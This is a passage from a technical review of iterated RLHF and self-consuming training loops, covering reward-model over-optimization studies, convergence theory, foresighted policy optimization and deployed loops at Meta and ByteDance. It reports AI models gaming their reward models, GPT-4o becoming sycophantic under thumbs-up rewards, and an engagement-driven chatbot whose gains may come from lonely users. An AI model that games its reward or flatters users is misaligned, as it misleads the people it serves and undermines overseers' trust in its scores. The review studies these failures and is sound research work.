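Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward model 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, they collected labels for 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy from the same initial checkpoint, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran nearly all variants with eight random seeds. They compared three choices a developer has to make.

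| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | newest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | pooling was clearly best, and sampling slightly beat newest only |
| Reward model | newest; mean of all scores; lowest of all scores; average of the weights | little difference with the 70-million-parameter proxy |
| Starting policy | original; latest; a mixture of earlier weights | original was most reliable, latest was worst |

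In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large divergences for the variants that restarted from the original policy. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four regardless of the design choices.

Pooling also gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round, so the advantage of pooling may come more from the number of labels than from their source. The variant that kept only the newest data is a cleaner test because it had as many labels as the first round and restarted from the same policy. It still did much better than the first round, which suggests that labels on a trained policy's answers are more useful than the same number of labels on the original policy's answers.

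Runs that started from the latest policy over-optimized again in the second round, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, which leaves the policy little variety to learn from. Mixing the weights improved the average score from round to round, but the worst seeds still did badly. A restart discards what the policy has learned, good and bad, so only the reward model carries progress into the next round.

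A larger proxy, with 160 million parameters, helped most when the policy maximized the mean or minimum of all the reward models' scores. By the fourth round, both methods performed almost as well as pooling the data.

The KL penalty had almost no effect in these runs. Its coefficient was $\tau=0.0001$, so a KL divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.02 moves a preference probability from 50% to 50.5%.

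### Refitting without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the original comparisons instead of collecting new ones. They give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was. Training then continues from the current policy, which also becomes the new KL reference, because they expect the refitted reward model to be accurate near it.

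In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary RLHF beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time according to a gold model. Two stages of the new method raised this to 71.4%, and three to 73.6%. A separate set of single runs tested parts of the method:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, reference reset | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
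| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from resetting the reference. Weakening a fixed penalty also helped but didn't match the full method. The reweighting was very mild because the researchers raised the probability ratios to the power 0.001 to keep them from becoming too noisy. Even a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times as likely got at most about 10% more weight.

The four-round study supports restarting from the original policy, while the study by Ackermann and colleagues supports continuing with a new reference. The strength of the penalty may explain this apparent conflict. Ackermann and colleagues used $\tau=0.05$, five hundred times the value in the four-round study, so the penalty kept their policy too close to its fixed reference, and updating the reference allowed further progress. In the four-round study, the penalty was so weak that the policy had already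 moved too far from the original.

### Is the loop too sensitive to converge?

An appendix by Wolf and colleagues describes iterated RLHF as performative prediction. The predictive model is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is the distribution of answers from the policy trained against it with reinforcement learning. A reward model is stable if refitting it on those answers leaves it unchanged. The appendix argues that the convergence theorem doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy, so no finite sensitivity $\varepsilon$ covers every case. It makes this argument briefly in words, without a proof or measurements.

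Without a KL penalty, if two answers tie for the highest reward, raising the reward of one by a millionth makes it the only optimal answer. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves more generally that when several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the optimal policy change abruptly.

A penalty removes the jump. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\tau)$, which changes smoothly with the reward. Xu proves a bound for training with an entropy bonus. Treating a whole answer as one action, if no answer's reward changes by more than $\Delta$, the share of probability that moves is at most

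$$\frac{\Delta}{2\tau}.$$

The same bound holds for a KL penalty with a fixed reference, because that penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a fixed extra reward of $\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If rewards change smoothly with $\phi$, the sensitivity is finite for any positive $\tau$. Strictly speaking, the appendix's argument therefore fails for the penalized objective used in its experiments.

In practice the policy can still be very sensitive to small changes in reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one gains 0.001 in reward, its probability rises to 50.5% at $\tau=0.05$ but to 99.995% at $\tau=0.0001$.

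For the theorem to guarantee convergence, the sensitivity must be small enough as well as finite. Suppose the reward model is linear in $n$ features, and the policy reaches its exact optimum each round. The convergence proof, repeated with the bound above, then guarantees that the loop settles if $\tau>4B^2/\gamma$, where $B$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $\gamma$ is the curvature of the reward model's loss. Unless developers add a penalty on the reward model's parameters, $\gamma$ is at most $B^2/(2n)$, so the guarantee requires $\tau>8n$. Usual values of $\tau$ are at most 0.1, so the appendix's conclusion that the theorem gives no assurance still holds, although this calculation is crude.

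Real training may also be less sensitive than exact optimization. PPO takes a limited number of steps, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that PPO implicitly penalizes distance from a recent policy. If data is pooled across rounds, the newest answers in round $k$ make up only $1/k$ of the pool, so a sudden change in the policy moves the training data less.

A stronger KL penalty may make the loop more stable without improving the answers. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher.

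### The policy as leader

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, ask what the policy would do if its training accounted for the reward model's next refit. They treat the loop as a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader, and the reward model is the follower, whose response $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the best fit to the policy's answers. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) traces this arrangement to STA-RLHF, a method from 2024.

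Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's average score minus the KL penalty. The leader's objective is $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

The usual gradient treats the reward model as fixed. The steering term measures how changing the policy's answers affects the policy's score by changing the next reward model. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this extra term distinguishes a leader from a player who moves at the same time as the other player.

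Ordinary iterated RLHF omits the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates. Refitting the reward model corrects those scores, but by then the policy has moved to other answers that the reward model has little training data on.

The steering term makes the objective exactly right when people give numerical ratings and developers fit the reward model by least squares with a constant term and no regularization. After each refit, the average score of the policy's answers equals their average true rating, so a policy that maximizes its score after the refit maximizes true quality (minus the KL penalty).

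With pairwise comparisons, the constant cancels and this guarantee no longer holds. The leader still maximizes its score rather than the quality of its answers. Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact steering term can reward answers that push the reward model toward overrating them. They claim only that accounting for the next refit can improve alignment.

### A stable loop with poor answers

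A one-dimensional version of their toy problem shows what dropping the steering term can do. Let an answer be a number $y$ with true quality $10e^{-0.3(y-2)^2}$, which peaks at $y=2$. The reward model scores the answer as $wy$ and can learn only the slope $w$. The policy maximizes $wy-0.1y^2$, where the quadratic term stands in for the KL penalty, so it chooses $y=5w$.

If the reward model starts with a small positive slope and adjusts in small steps, the loop settles at $y=3.96$, where quality is only 3.1. (With a complete refit each round, the loop overshoots and doesn't settle there.) The reward model scores this answer exactly right, but gives the best answer, $y=2$, a score of 1.6 instead of 10. The policy no longer writes $y=2$, so retraining doesn't correct this score.

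At $y=3.96$ the usual gradient is zero and the steering term is $-4.5$. Following both would bring the policy to $y=1.94$, where its quality is 9.99.

The stopping points correspond to performative stability and performative optimality. Like plain retraining, the usual gradient ignores the model's effect on its own data. A loop that stops where this gradient is zero is therefore stable, but a policy is optimal only if the usual gradient and the term for that effect sum to zero. Gauthier and colleagues say in an appendix that their misaligned equilibrium mirrors results in which standard algorithms reach stability rather than optimality. The term-by-term match above is an inference from their formula.

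It also matters which learner counts as the model. Wolf and colleagues judge the reward model by its prediction error and suggest that a stable one would not be over-optimized. In the example, the stable reward model has no error on its own data, so by their definition it is even performatively optimal. Yet it is over-optimized: as the policy moves from $y=2$ to $y=3.96$, the reward model's score rises from 0.8 to 3.1 while quality falls from 10 to 3.1.

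### A correction and its cost

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an estimate of the steering term to the score. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for large models. They simplify it by considering only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. For numerical ratings, the correction is

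$$-\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2,$$

where $U(y)$ is the true rating. It lowers the score of an overrated answer and raises that of an underrated one, especially where training changes the score easily.

This "relaxed" version computes one extra gradient per answer, but it also requires the true rating of every candidate. A "lookahead" version compares two successive reward models instead of using true ratings. If the newer model lowered an answer's score relative to a reference answer, the older one probably overrated it.

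The toy experiments used the relaxed version. In one, answers had ten dimensions, the best possible quality was 10, and the reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged close to it. Results were similar across five seeds. The comparison favors the correction, which gives the policy direct access to true quality.

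Either of two simpler changes also largely eliminated the collapse: using a reward model with layers of 256 units, or training on the full history of answers. Enlarging the store of recent answers from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. The four-round study likewise found that pooled data and larger reward models reduced over-optimization.

The language-model test started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short candidate answers to one prompt, and training made the top-scoring one more probable. Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable. Another language model compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

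| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is weak. Its one-sided $p$-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run, so these tests don't account for differences between runs. MMLU scores stayed near 49% for all three policies.

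The relaxed result is clearer but harder to interpret. The simulated judge of "true" preferences was a frozen copy of the starting model, which rated each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer. Correcting toward those ratings also pulls the policy back toward the starting model, much as a KL penalty would, and this loop had no explicit KL penalty. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of foresight from the effect of that pull. Some wins may also come from refusals, since the final judge penalized false statements and the relaxed policy sometimes declined to answer, even when asked to name the United Arab Emirates.

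Some evidence supports the approximations themselves. In the lookahead run, the estimate of whether the reward model overrated an answer had the correct sign 92.7% of the time. The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, but this assumption failed at all 81 points checked in the ten-dimensional experiment. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one with the inverted matrix, with an average cosine of 0.96.

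The language-model pipeline took about ten hours on a laptop, with the final judging done remotely. The extra gradients took little compute because only the reward model's last layer was trained. A reward model with all its weights trainable would need a gradient through the full network for every candidate answer. Developers would still have to tune the strength of the correction, which was 10 for the relaxed version and 350 for lookahead.

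## Loops that run through users

The experiments on reward models kept people's preferences fixed. A deployed product can change who uses it, what they ask and what they like. Most of the theory covers simplified versions of this loop, but Meta and ByteDance have published results from products with millions of users.

### Retraining on the answers users choose

Users of an image generator or a chatbot often see several candidates and keep one. If they post it online, or the developer logs the choice, that candidate can end up in the next model's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies this process over many rounds. In each round, the policy $\pi_t$ produces $K$ candidates, and a user picks candidate $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{s\,r(y)}$. The reward $r$ measures how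 much people like a candidate, and $s$ measures how strongly their choices depend on $r$. The next model learns to imitate only the chosen candidates, without a KL penalty.

With two candidates, a round multiplies each answer's probability by twice its win rate against the current policy. If 60% of people prefer A to B and the model starts evenly split, A's probability is 55% after one round and 89% after ten. With a very large number of candidates, the update becomes

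$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{s\,r}]}.$$

This is the RLHF update with $\tau=1/s$ and a reference that developers reset every round. Imitating users' choices therefore optimizes the model for their preferences without fitting a reward model. The average of $e^{s\,r}$ rises each round by its variance divided by its mean, so the answers keep improving until all the remaining answers are equally good.

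Real users assign different rewards to the same answer. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) lets the reward vary randomly. With many candidates and $s=1$, the loop concentrates on the answer with the highest average of $e^{r}$, which may not be the one most people prefer. Suppose A has a reward of 1 for everyone, while B has a reward of 3 for 20% of people and 0 for the rest. The average of $e^{r}$ is 4.8 for B and 2.7 for A, so the loop concentrates on B, although 80% of people prefer A.

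This result depends on how the variation enters the model. Zhao and colleagues draw it independently for each candidate, as if a different person rated each one. Wei and colleagues write down, but don't analyze, a version in which each group of users applies its own tastes to all the candidates. With the same numbers and fixed tastes, that loop settles at 81% A and 19% B. When B becomes rare, the people who love it still pick it out of a large set, which keeps it in the training data. Disagreement between users can therefore preserve variety without any outside data.

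### When tastes follow the model

Wei and colleagues add a second feedback path, from the model's output to users' tastes. Each answer has a feature vector $\varphi(y)$ of length 1, which might describe its topic or style. A vector $w_t$ describes what users currently like, and the reward is the inner product $\langle w_t,\varphi(y)\rangle$. With many candidates, a round consists of two updates:

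$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=(1-\lambda)\,q(y)+\lambda\,\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{s\langle w_t,\varphi(y)\rangle}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[e^{s\langle w_t,\varphi\rangle}\big]},$$

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\rho)\,w_t+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[\varphi].$$

Here $q$ is a fixed distribution of reference data, such as human-written text, and $\lambda$ is the share of training data that users chose from the model's output. Users' tastes move toward the model's average output at rate $\rho$.

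Without reference data, at $\lambda=1$, the policy stops changing only when all its remaining answers have the same reward. The loop can therefore settle on any single answer, with users' tastes matching that answer.

A model's initial tendencies can override users' preferences. Suppose two answers, A and B, have unrelated features, and let $s=1$ and $\rho=0.1$. The model initially gives A 60% of the time, although 52% of users prefer B.

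| Round | Model gives A | Users who prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 51% |
| 20 | 85% | 58% |
| 25 | 98% | 63% |
| Limit | 100% | 73% |

Users' choices at first move the model toward B, but their tastes shift toward A faster than the model moves away from it, so A wins. If 53% of users had preferred B at the start, B would have won.

Wei and colleagues' lock-in theorem covers much less. For answers with unrelated features, its guarantee that A takes over applies only if the model already gives A more than 87.5% of the time and users' tastes already nearly match A.

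### How much reference data is enough

Zhao and colleagues prove that if users' tastes are fixed and the candidate set is very large, any positive share of reference data leads the loop to a single limit, under some technical conditions. For $K$ candidates, they guarantee this when $\lambda<1/K$, where $\lambda$ is the share of training data that doesn't come from the reference data. Suppose two policies differ on a share $d$ of their output. If each draws $K$ candidates, the two sets differ with probability at most $Kd$, and so do the users' choices. Mixing in reference data multiplies this difference by $\lambda$, so the update is a contraction when $\lambda K<1$, however strongly users prefer some candidates to others.

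Zhao and colleagues show that enough reference data also keeps a small change in rewards from changing the policy by much. Without reference data, a tiny change can decide which of two tied answers the policy favors, as in RLHF without a KL penalty.

Drifting tastes make the requirement stricter. Wei and colleagues prove that the policy and users' tastes converge together to a unique equilibrium if

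$$\lambda\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2s}(2+e^{2s}),\qquad L_w=2s\,e^{4s}.$$

The constant $L_p$ bounds how much a change in the policy affects users' choices, and $L_w$ does the same for a change in tastes. The drift rate $\rho$ affects how quickly the loop converges but doesn't appear in the condition.

These constants are so large that the condition allows user-chosen output to make up only 0.28% of the training data at $s=1$, and only about one part in ten billion at $s=5$. Even if users choose at random, it allows no more than a sixth, although the process would then converge for any share below 1. For small candidate sets, a tighter bound comes from replacing $L_p$ with $K$, by the argument about differing candidates, and $L_w$ with $s/2$, because a change in tastes can shift the choice probabilities by at most that factor. The rest of the proof still works, and the condition becomes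 $\lambda(K+s)<1$. With two candidates and $s=5$, it allows a share of up to 14%.

In the two-answer example, one can calculate the exact threshold. With many candidates and evenly split reference data, the even split is stable when

$$\lambda<\frac{2}{2+s}.$$

At $s=5$, that is 29%. Above the threshold, the loop again has two outcomes. At $\lambda=0.5$, one answer ends up with 73% of the probability, and the starting point determines which. With fixed tastes, the same amount of reference data would give a single outcome, so a minimum share is needed here because tastes drift.

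### Tests with images and news

Wei and colleagues tested their model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 candidates, simulated users chose 5,000 from the whole pool, with $s=5$ and $\rho=0.01$, and the generator trained on them for 1,000 steps. When the users initially preferred airplanes and there was no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output instead.

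The same thing happened with text when GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, generated news items on four topics for users who liked sports. Sports exceeded 90% of its output by round 10. Its behavior was less regular than the theory predicts. The topic shares fluctuated from round to round, and they were uneven even when the model trained only on balanced real news.

With $\lambda=0.1$ and balanced reference data, all ten image classes stayed close to 10% from both initial user tastes. Wei and colleagues take this as support for a unique equilibrium, but it is a weak test. When 90% of the training data is balanced, an exact learner must give each class between 9% and 19% of its output, whatever users choose. Because tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the output each round, 82% of the initial taste remained after 20 rounds. The two runs therefore had similar outputs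 but very different user tastes, so the joint system had not converged.

In a run at $\lambda=0.5$, airplanes settled at about 50% of the output. At this setting, the equations for ten classes with unrelated features have no unique equilibrium. An even split is stable, but so are states in which one class takes about half of the output. Wei and colleagues also tried much faster drift, $\rho=0.3$, without reference data. Tastes first moved toward the still-balanced output, which slowed the takeover but didn't prevent it.

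Developers can also choose the reference data to protect particular kinds of output. If a third of the training data is reference data and 24% of that third shows frogs, frogs make up at least 8% of the whole training set even if users never choose one. Wei and colleagues used this to find the cheapest mixture that protects four image classes. All four were still above the 8% target after 20 rounds, at about two thirds of the cost of 80% balanced reference data. In the GPT-2 test, the protected topic reached 14.0%, short of its 15% target.

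### When underserved users leave

A model can also change its audience. If it works badly for some people, they may stop using it, and the next training set will contain fewer of their requests. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this with political news. Models continued articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and then trained on their own continuations. Over three rounds, the researchers cut the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22%. They then used a classifier to measure how many of the model's continuations leaned right on a balanced test set of 1,000 articles.

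For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 55.9% to 71.4% when each round started from the previous model. When the mix of articles changed in the same way but training used the real continuations, the share rose only to 59.8%. Most of the increase therefore came from training on generated text.

A comparison with Llama 2 7B suggests that the departure of users added little.

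| Training articles | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Same articles every round, constant mix | 58.0% | 70.6% |
| New articles every round, constant mix | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| New articles every round, fewer left-leaning ones | 58.0% | 74.0% |

Wang, Cai and colleagues compare the top and bottom rows and conclude that performative feedback speeds up the growth of bias. But those rows also differ in whether the articles are new. The middle row differs from the top row only in that respect, and its bias grew just as much as when left-leaning users departed. The departures also followed a fixed schedule rather than responding to the model's performance, so the experiment doesn't test a complete feedback loop.

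A small additional test replaced imitation with DPO. The same model still wrote the answers, but an outside program labelled the pairs only by how coherent the text was, a quality unrelated to politics. The right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, and coherence improved. This single test suggests that the source of the labels may matter more than the source of the answers.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

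*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the most detailed public account of such a loop in a real product. It describes 15 versions of the language model behind AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released another eight between August 2024 and March 2025, about one a month. The goal was to increase engagement.

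Each version went through the following steps:

1. Collect conversations from the latest model, both from the public and from internal testers. Filter them for safety and privacy, remove near-duplicates, and let no character account for more than 3% of the data.
2. Have trained annotators compare alternative responses and rewrite bad ones.
3. Train reward models on all the comparisons so far.
4. Generate several responses to recent user messages, keep the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on these and other examples.
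5. Make small corrections to safety and style with DPO, then train with reinforcement learning against a reward model.
6. Test candidate models offline, and compare the best with the current version in a seven-day A/B test on real users.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the team first used online DPO and later switched to a version of GRPO, which uses the scores of all the responses to a prompt. Compared directly with online DPO, GRPO raised one of the two engagement measures by 1.5%. The reference policy was a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints, a middle option between keeping the reference fixed and fully resetting it.

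Users have less direct influence here than in the theoretical models. Their messages become training prompts, but annotators supply most of the preference labels, and the annotation guidelines changed little over time. This partly protects the judge from drifting as the product changes.

The data still changed from batch to batch. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's pairs from recorded conversations but on only 57.2% of October's. Adding October's comparisons to its training raised its agreement on October's pairs to 72.1%. The model's new behavior may have caused some of this shift, but new features and changes in what users talked about could have too. Recent data was also more useful for training. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on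 prompts from earlier models' conversations.

### Engagement gains and the failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues measure engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of measurement periods in which a user is active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who are active at all. The table shows the change from the current version in each A/B test. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses, on prompts from the public and from internal testers.

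| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user traffic | Preferred, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

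The paper's main result is that seven of the eight versions increased engagement. This is true for each measure separately, but only six versions improved on both. Four improved on both if we count only changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

In version 12, the reward model's approval on user traffic reached its highest level while engagement stalled or fell. Nie and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization. They then capped the reward model's preference for a new version at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

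The ceiling doesn't fit Nie and colleagues' own data well. Version 14 exceeded it after they had set it, reaching 68.1% on user traffic, and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, released before the ceiling was set, was also above it and did well. The gap between the two traffic sources distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 percentage points compared with at most 11 for any other version. They also treat a large gap as a warning sign. The evidence for either rule is weak because there was only one clear failure.

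The A/B tests compare two models over one week. They can't detect a slow change in users' tastes, because people in both groups have already used earlier versions and any lasting effect on them cancels out. The paper also doesn't report how varied each version's responses were, so it can't rule out the gradual concentration that the theory predicts.

Engagement can also rise without users being better off. People may talk to a character more because they enjoy it, or because they are lonely or find it hard to stop, and all of these count as success under the two measures. Nie and colleagues didn't measure users' well-being, but they report improvements in other qualities. For example, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

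### Thumbs-up as a reward

The Meta team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They found that these predictions did not work well as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, and rarely gave one for a useful clarifying question. After version 12, the team used the predictions only to help choose example responses for fine-tuning.

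OpenAI's 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes a related problem, in which an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the problem. It also believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

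Users' choices can also carry a model's habits into the next round without any reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the responses before the reward model scored them, but the model's responses still went from an average of 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation history in the prompts, because models tend to copy the style of earlier messages. Those messages include responses from previous versions, so fixing the reward model alone doesn't remove this feedback.

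### Less variety in suggested questions

In *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured variety in a product loop. Their system suggests questions a user might want to ask a chatbot, based on summaries of that user's past conversations. It runs in a ByteDance product with hundreds of millions of users.

The training method is a form of iterated DPO. The current model writes many questions for each user, and a ranking model predicts which ones the user will click and how many conversations will follow. A search then uses these scores, plus a bonus for variety, to build a winning list of questions and several losing lists. The printed loss doesn't include a reference policy, but the training pairs also contain questions written by a separate teacher model.

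Zheng and colleagues compared models trained on data from three successive periods.

| Training data | Ranking score above baseline | Distinct keywords | Distinct interest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 30.8 | 6.25 |
| Middle | 70% | 30.8 | 6.14 |
| Latest | 80% | 28.8 | 5.28 |

Scores rose while the number of interest categories fell by 16%, with most of the fall in the last period. Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall to a ranking model that increasingly favored a small set of popular interests. The rise in scores is harder to interpret, because they scored all three models with the latest ranking model, and the newest of the three had been trained on that ranking model's preferences.

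In an A/B test that lasted more than a month, the full system raised the rate at which users clicked on suggestions by 9.4%, but it raised the number of days they used the product by only 0.18%. Most of the extra clicks therefore didn't lead users to use the product on more days.

The teacher's questions, which came from outside the loop, did much to preserve variety in this test. When Zheng and colleagues removed them from the preference pairs, the number of interest categories fell from 5.28 to 3.20 and the number of keywords from 28.8 to 16.1. The ranking score, which the loop was designed to maximize, also fell from 80% to 34% above the baseline.

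## Rises and drops measured over rounds with an outside judge

In a deployed product, the model, its users and their requests all change together, so it is hard to tell why one version does worse than the last. Experiments with a fixed outside judge are easier to interpret. In most of them, the model improves for two or three rounds. Later rounds are less well documented because few experiments run past four.

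Fu and Xue (2026) ran the typical loop described at the start, Nan and colleagues (2026) compared methods for finding a Nash equilibrium, and Roe and colleagues (2026) followed traits such as superstitious optimism. In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to rewrite users' prompts for an image generator. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) worked on math problems. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) and *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied chat models whose answers kept getting longer.

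| Experiment | Model | Prompts | Judge | Rounds | $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Xue | Llama 3.2 3B | HH dialogues | reward model, 10% of labels flipped | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Nan and colleagues, INPO | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | reward model | 3, one run 6 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.0075 |
| Roe and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | requests for advice | fixed rule: newest model wins | 4 or more | 1 | 1/2 | 0.025–0.4 |
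| Chen, Pan and colleagues | Llama 3 70B and others | image requests | vision-language model | more than 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | GSM8K math problems | known answers | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | OpenChat 3.5 7B | Nectar chat prompts | reward model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.01–0.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | Mistral 7B and 12B | UltraFeedback and self-written | ranking model | varied | 1 | 1 | – |

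The runs by Fu and Xue and by Liu, Zhou and colleagues use existing pairs in the first round, so $\lambda$ is 1 only from the second round on. The next table gives the main scores by round, in percent. The remaining studies show their results by round mostly as curves.

| Experiment and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Xue, wins against the starting model | 50.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | |
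| Fu and Xue, length-controlled wins against GPT-4.1 nano | – | – | 28.7 | 23.4 | |
| Nan and colleagues, INPO on Arena-Hard | 36.4 | – | 52.4 | 50.8 | |
| Pang and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, length penalty | 17.7 | 29.4 | 42.1 | 50.5 | |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, no penalty | 17.7 | – | – | 45.5 | |

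### Wrong labels

Fu and Xue trained on the helpfulness part of HH, a public set of human comparisons, and swapped the winner and the loser in 10% of the pairs. GPT-4.1 nano then compared each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with the starting model's answers. The win rate peaked in round two and fell by 1.8 points in round three. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone could produce a drop of that size, but two other measures fell further. The length-controlled win rate fell by 5.3 points, and the win rate on prompts from UltraFeedback, which were not in the training data, fell from 57.4% to 51.1%.

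Fu and Xue call this over-optimization, but the training score fell along with quality. The reward model that had labelled the pairs gave the test answers an average score of 0.621 after round two and 0.589 after round three, so the policy was not gaining reward at the expense of quality.

They also varied the share of wrong labels. If each label is wrong with probability $f$, the preferences that the model learns from become

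$$P'_{ij}-\tfrac12=(1-2f)\left(P_{ij}-\tfrac12\right).$$

At $f=0.1$ the preferences are a fifth weaker. At $f=0.5$ they vanish, and at $f=0.7$ they are reversed, with 40% of their original strength. The table shows win rates against the starting model for the plain loop, which resets the reference every round, and for a version with an averaged reference. Both share the first round.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Plain, round 2 | Plain, round 3 | Averaged, round 2 | Averaged, round 3 |
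|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

The plain loop improved in every round without flipped labels, but with 70% of labels flipped, it got worse in every round, falling from 49.2% to 42.8%. Fu and Xue take this decline as a sign that noise accumulates. However, at that flip rate, the worse answer is labeled the winner in most pairs. A loop that learned perfectly from these labels would also produce worse and worse answers, so the decline could occur without instability.

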